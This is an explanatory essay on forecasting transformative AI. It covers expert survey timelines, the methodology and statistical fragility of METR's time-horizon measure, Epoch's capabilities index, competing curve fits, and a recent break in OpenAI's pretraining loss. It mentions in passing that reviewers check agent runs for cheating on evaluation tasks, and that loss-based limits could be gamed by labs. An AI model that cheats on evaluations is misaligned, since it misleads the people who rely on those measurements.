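Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought transformative AI would take at least 30 to 35 years because the ability to act as an agent might be much harder to build than specialized intelligence. In April 2025 he discussed his views with Patel in a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". The Metacast listing for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gives his timeline as 2045 or later and mentions hardware and complementary innovations, meaning the other inventions AI would need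 to transform the economy. These forecasts concern slightly different events, but a median of 2040 is at least five years earlier.

The median also doesn't show how Erdil's forecast is spread over time. Assuming an intelligence explosion would quickly bring full automation, he gives full automation a 20% chance of arriving in the next two years and only about a 30% chance of arriving in the twelve years after that. He therefore expects either very fast change or a long wait. Both men thought their probabilities were close enough that society needs a serious plan in either case, though Erdil considers it too early for a pause.

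### The June 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between April 20 and May 11.

The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The AI can cost at most five times as much as the human labor. Survey respondents estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then when this would happen, assuming it does.

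The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80% for the first question. For the second, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Reports of "AGI by 2050" can easily omit that the date assumes AGI will happen. With an 80% chance that it ever happens, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. On the same rough calculation, the experts' unconditional probability reaches 50% only around 2057. The panel was also forecasting a milestone well short of superintelligence. That milestone is easier to reach than TED-AI in one way, because the AI has to beat 90th-percentile professionals rather than the very best, but harder in others, because the AI must be on sale at a limited price and a majority of panelists must recognize it.

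Despite their late dates, the experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be more important still, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

The median also hides much disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the panel's earlier surveys, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

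### What the panel could not have known

The survey closed six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic and before the autumn's results in mathematics. The panel's earlier answers suggest that the mathematics results would have surprised its members. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is a chance of about 6% a year, but AI did so in little more than one year.

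Panelists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. But the experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies that doublings would then suddenly slow to one every 30 to 40 months. No trend in METR's data produces such a slowdown. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder one. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals held exactly this combination of views. Still, theasymmetry suggests that many panelists extended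 the trend for a few months and then relied on a general expectation that things take longer.

### What would count against the later dates

The year 2050 comes from the panelists' judgment, which they explain in writing, rather than from a fitted curve, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to judgment-based extinction probabilities also applies to it. Superforecasters generally have a strong record, but they have underestimated AI. The institute can learn more before 2050 by asking the same people again. If their dates hardly move after METR's report and the Riemann proof, their written reasons should show what they think those events left unchanged.

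Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of "decades" on earlier technologies, especially electricity. This comparison has the same weakness they find in other people's reference classes, since electricity could not help a factory owner redesign the factory, and AI might. They have also said that a new breakthrough in capabilities should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are better tests, as is how quickly organizations reorganize. If large firms or whole professions rebuilt their work around AI within a few years, the comparison with electricity would fail.

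Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If both predictions come true, that will hardly help to decide between him and Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year. A better test would be whether a company that had fully automated its research then saw its AI make years of progress in months with roughly the same chips and data. If so, Erdil's main reason for doubt would be gone.

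If 2029 arrives without an intelligence explosion, that would be only modest evidence for Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally, and took Kokotajlo's probability to be exactly 50%, should then be about 62% confident in Erdil's forecast and 38% in Kokotajlo's.

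## Whether the measurements track the abilities that matter

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI abilities usually start from METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both come mostly from tests that a computer can score, but much of an AI researcher's work has no answer key. Construct validity is statisticians' term for how well a measurement captures the ability it is meant to capture. If a measure has low construct validity, a forecast based on it can be wrong even if the trend continues exactly as predicted.

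### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks that test skills for research or software engineering. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in its later suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

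METR then runs an AI agent on every task, usually six to eight times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The agent succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β).

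METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. For a one-hour task, (1/12)^0.6 is about 0.23, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.23, or roughly 82%. For a 40-hour task it is 33%. If β were 1 and the 50% horizon were still 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be three hours, so the 50% horizon alone doesn't show how reliable an AI is.

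An AI with a 12-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people 12 hours. The AI usually needs less time than that, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

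METR also times people who know little about the project when they start. It compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks professionals doing similar work in their own jobs would be faster. A forecaster who treats an eight-hour horizon as equal to an experienced employee's working day will therefore set the threshold for automated research too low.

### How the models outran the tests

Measuring an AI's time horizon accurately requires tasks that the AI fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The change narrowed the range around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon, lowering the upper bound from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

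METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses. In May, METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

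The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When an AI passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The fitted curve still crosses 50%, but the crossing point depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the formula for the curve.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a forum post, argues that the chart is too noisy to show changes over short periods. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, though the later model was obviously more capable. The overlap exaggerates the problem somewhat, because both models took many of the same tasks, and an unrepresentative selection would tend to shift both estimates in the same direction. But the noise is still a serious limitation for forecasts that depend on growth having sped up in the past few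 months.

Replacing tasks can also change the measured rate of past progress. The January suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%.

### Choices that move the numbers

In March 2026 METR examined how much its results would change under other reasonable analytical choices. The table gives rounded figures for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the edge of the suite.

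| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Use the same slope for every AI | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
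| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour |

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and counting those failures as successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 instead of raising it. Under the logistic formula, such failures are almost impossible for a strong AI unless the curve is shallow. Including them therefore flattens the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

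Of METR's methods, using the same slope for every AI best predicted the results left out of the fit. The drop after removing public tasks came almost entirely from a few research engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR's overestimates are probably largest for the tasks that look longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR thought the correction might be about 30% for these models but couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

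Even the lowest figure in the table is just inside METR's original range, and using it changes a forecast only modestly. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes about 1.2 doublings, which delays any threshold by less than five months if horizons double every four months. An error that grew with task length would change the forecast more, because it would also distort the estimated doubling time.

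*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looked for such an error by calculating how uncertainty about human times affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's alternatives had lowered them. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the lengths of those tasks, and true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

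### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on results from 26 AIs and all 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each test-taker answered correctly. They then related difficulty to the time a task takes humans using a flexible curve, so that difficulty could rise faster at some task lengths than at others.

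The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A slight improvement can therefore take an AI from two-minute tasks to half-hour tasks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of task length adds 0.2 points of difficulty inside the flat stretch and one point outside it. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings. An AI would then have to gain about 0.7 points of ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes, inside the flat stretch, but 3.3 points to go from 30 minutes to five hours, outside it. METR's logarithmic chart gives both steps the same height.

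On all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used, their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's ranges. For the strongest AIs, the two methods give nearly the same estimates. The flat stretch therefore mainly affects how forecasters interpret past progress. Someone who treats the doublings of the GPT-4 era as equal to later ones will misjudge how much improvement a doubling usually takes.

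Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their method doesn't use release dates, so it neither assumes nor explains this growth. For the sake of the analysis, they also accept that METR's tasks represent real ones, that a single ability score per AI is enough, and that the time humans take on a task is meaningful and well measured. They note that human time is a much weaker guide to what AI can do in some other areas. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI performance for understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

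When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's ability score, rescaled but not converted into human time, the points happened to match METR's published chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. This supports the trend more than the dates forecast from it, because forecasters state their thresholds in human time, such as one month or ten years.

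Nobody has measured how difficulty relates to human completion time for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue, and think the curve could become unusually flat or steep. The AI Futures Project argues that long tasks need mostly the same skills as shorter ones, which implies that the curve will flatten. In that case, a small improvement in AI could take time horizons from weeks to years. If very long projects require abilities that shorter ones never test, the same improvement would add far less.

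### Tasks without an answer key

METR updated its measurements on November 20, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

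The models did worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. They did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

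The gap is likely due in part to how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose a research direction this way is harder, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong.

Designing a good evaluation takes some of the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must have. If AIs have a one-week horizon on checkable tasks, a SAR could therefore arrive soon or much later. The grades for evaluation design show that AI judgment is improving, but two grades a year apart are not enough to extrapolate from. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

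### How Epoch AI merges benchmarks

Any single suite eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, again with a form of item-response theory. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce the known results with the formula

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

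A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models tested on several benchmarks make scores on those benchmarks comparable. Suppose an old model scores 20% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 90%. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 10% and the latest one scores 70%. If both slopes are 1, the newer model is 3.6 capability points ahead of the old one, and the latest is 3.0 points ahead of the newer one. The latest model is therefore 6.6 points ahead of the oldest, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

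The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Nguyen and Fithian, not tying the scores to anything external lets Epoch AI merge many benchmarks but makes the resulting index harder to interpret.

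The ECI has no score that marks superintelligence. No superintelligent system has taken the tests, and a benchmark stops separating models once they all score close to 100%. A forecaster can extend the line to any score but must then relate that score to what an AI could do, as the AI Futures Project does when it estimates how much each ECI point speeds up research. The forecast date is only as reliable as this relationship, which has to hold at scores no AI has reached. If most benchmarks contain questions with checkable answers, the ECI also shares the main weakness of time horizons.

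### Scores against work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison with real work by covering how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

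A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. If similar models produced both results, the difference is about 13-fold, or 3.7 doublings. At the recent pace, a forecaster starting from OpenAI's figure would predict that models reach any given threshold a little over a year later than one starting from METR's.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% success. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon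 grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular charts would predict.

The comparison shows the risk of treating a converted benchmark score as a description of real work, but the ratios are uncertain. The 26.7 hours is an estimate made by using one index to extend another, not a METR measurement. Company staff also know their projects well, so a task that takes them 12 minutes might take one of METR's freelancers much longer.

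Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. That alone could produce a tenfold gap at 80% success, without any difference in ability. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that would cut the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 7, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to between six and seven.

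Naam's finding about growth matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. A constant gap delays every milestone by the same amount, but a widening one means that the benchmark trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish that the gap is widening. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, although the 2027 forecasts rely mostly on that company.

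Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). AI models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A test of one technique can't provide a trend or a date, but finding such techniques is part of what a SAR would have to do. A forecaster who relies on time horizons has to explain why models that do so well on long coding tasks fell so far short on this one.

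## Which curve fits the data and how far it can be extended

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published METR's first estimate of how fast time horizons grow. They plotted the horizons of leading models from 2019 to early 2025 on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line. Horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and its o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. o3 was above the fitted line, suggesting that growth had sped up.

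In January 2026 METR repeated the calculation with its larger set of tasks, and the doubling time depended heavily on which years it included. It was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The interval around the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the original estimate of seven months. But the old tasks had given 165 days for the same period, so part of the change came from the new tasks.

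### From 12 hours to a working month

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take at three of these rates.

| Task length | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
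|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 22 months | 32 months | 52 months |

A month-long horizon would therefore arrive in January 2027, June 2027 or spring 2028, depending on the rate. The starting point matters about as much. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the middle rate, a horizon of one working month is 21 months away if the low figure is right and 6 months away if the high one is. The rate matters more when the trend is extended further. For a working year, the choice of rate changes the date by 30 months, while the starting point still changes it by about 15.

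The slowest trend line looks too slow. On that line, models would not finish tasks as long as a working week until February 2027, but METR's November 2026 update found that the best models could already finish tasks of about that length. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the comparison is only rough.

An AI with a one-month horizon would still be far from superintelligence. It would succeed at only half of the software and research tasks that take people a month, and those tasks would all have clear instructions. Kwa and colleagues stress that they are not forecasting "1-month AGI", a proposed term for AI that does better on a task in any field than most knowledgeable people who have a month to work on it. Even that standard is well below the level of the best experts in every field.

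Kwa and colleagues' central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the models from 2024 and 2025 moved much of the probability to 2027, but there were just seven of them. The interval covers measurement noise but not future changes in the trend or differences between the tests and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger sources of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trends to horizons of a week, a month and a year. It too describes its dates as what happens if the trend continues, and its date ranges reflect only which models went into the fit.

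### An S-curve through the same points

All three columns assume exponential growth, and *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to something faster. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They used an S-shaped curve in which the horizon at time t is

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here γ is the ceiling, k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to 15 leading models, the last from November 2025, and got an inflection point of June 6, 2025.

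An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates around that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the curve would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

The S-curve fitted the past data very well, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which their fit was designed to minimize, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, a 20% error on the last model in the data, with a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 1,200 to the sum of squares. A 20% error on the first version of GPT-4, with a horizon of about five minutes, adds about 1. The S-curve therefore matches the latest models closely but is barely affected by the early years, when growth was plainly exponential. It also has three adjustable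 parameters, while the exponential has two.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair and say they tested every curve on the same points they used to fit it, because there were too few to hold any back. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts" rather than to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible.

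### What METR measured afterwards

METR's estimates for later models exceeded the ceiling of three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, though with a very wide interval. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on its new tasks, and even the bottom of that interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The new tasks account for some of the difference, since they raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours, still less than half of METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6.

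By May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend.

The ECI also shows no slowdown in mid-2025. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 2.9 points between April and August 2025, or about 9 points a year. It then rose by 8.6 points between August 2025 and March 2026, or about 15 points a year. Each rate depends on only two models, but the rate would have fallen if scores were reaching a plateau.

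The failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out another that levels off later. Well before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. At 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below the exponential it started on, at 25% it is 25% below, and at the inflection point it is half as high. METR's intervals for its strongest models extend at least a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement therefore might not reveal a coming plateau until the curve was about halfway to its ceiling, although several low measurements in a row would reveal it sooner.

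### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which ability has two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning ability comes from later training that teaches the model to work through a problem step by step. Each follows its own S-curve. Because the two multiply, reasoning can keep total ability growing after base ability levels off, and the total can look like one steady exponential. Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced technologies. Growth continues until the last technology passes its inflection point, and then stops unless somebody invents another.

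The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about July 2026, so the measurements that contradicted the simple S-curve came too early to test this model's plateau, but later ones can. Reasoning is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so with base ability nearly flat, the horizon could at most double from then on. METR's seven-month doubling trend, starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, reaches about six hours in July 2026, which would put the ceiling at about 12 hours. The week-long tasks in METR's November update are more than three times as long. The calculation is rough and compares results from two sets of tasks, but the horizons had exceeded both the plateau and the seven-month exponential.

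The model's condition is harder to dismiss than its dates. If growth has come from a succession of new techniques, extending the line means predicting more of them, and the past data points don't show whether anyone will find the next one. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit each one to early data and score its predictions of later data. Epoch AI did this with eight curves in April 2026. It fitted them to data from the first few AI models, measured their prediction errors over the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the error over six months. Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped individual models or short stretches of data.

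It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

This is good evidence that progress was faster after 2024 than before. Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate, however, because several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure. WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because AI companies have not trained for those conditions, or because WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check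 the answers.

The test also provides little evidence about plateaus, because none of the eight curves had a ceiling and only two, the pair of lines and a single line with one bend, allowed for a slowdown. The winning pair of lines depends on a distinction that nobody could have drawn before the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, so a forecaster with the same eight curves in early 2024 could not have known where to put the break.

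In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. OpenAI set the record after the first speed-up and Anthropic after the second, so a chart of the best scores can suggest that the industry keeps accelerating, even though each company has sped up only once. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up couldn't simply be the result of the same reasoning training, arriving later. If so, a forecaster should extend the new slope and not expect it to steepen again.

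### A second yardstick, pretraining loss

In November 2026 a much sharper break appeared in a very different measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 1.67 in these cases. Measuring loss requires no human timings or answer key, and a model can't max it out as it can a benchmark.

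*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 predict unseen samples of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in this kind of prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives to the right token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

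The break is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. Under the standard scaling laws, each doubling of computing power shrinks the part of the loss that training can remove by the same fraction, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Thirteen models are very few, and the steep line depends on the handful released in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the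 published figures don't correct for this, longer tokens would have made the newer models look worse and the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was. Mowshowitz thinks the break is probably real.

Even a real break could have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied its backlog of ideas and unused computing power in quick succession. gw isn't committed to this explanation but considers it the default.

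Anthropic's figures give this some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote it in reply to Pachocki, who had proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor limit on its own.

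The most important objection for forecasts is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

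Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game, that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. None of this would distort loss records kept only for research, but it could make the trend an unreliable guide once companies faced limits based on loss.

Kaplan's first objection applies in the other direction too, since a large fall in loss need not show up in what models can do. METR found no break in early 2026 in the ECI or its own capability index to match the one in loss. In a research note that Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers suggest a possible explanation: models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and OpenAI's models have gained from lower loss and longer answers in varying proportions. Until someone confirms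 this, a sevenfold faster fall in loss is no reason to move a date for superintelligence seven times closer. Nobody knows what loss a superhuman researcher would have, either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ge and colleagues' two-part model was therefore largely right that reasoning had taken over from base ability as the main source of progress at OpenAI. But pretraining then began to improve again, which their fitted curve did not allow for.

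### Why a known cause helps

Comparing curves with the data can rule some out, as it did with the three-and-a-half-hour ceiling, and can show that a rate has changed, but not how long the new rate will last. *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time*, a forum essay, argues that METR's line gives little reason for confidence because it doesn't reveal a mechanism. Someone who knows what caused a trend can check whether that cause is still operating, and sometimes whether it will be in two years.

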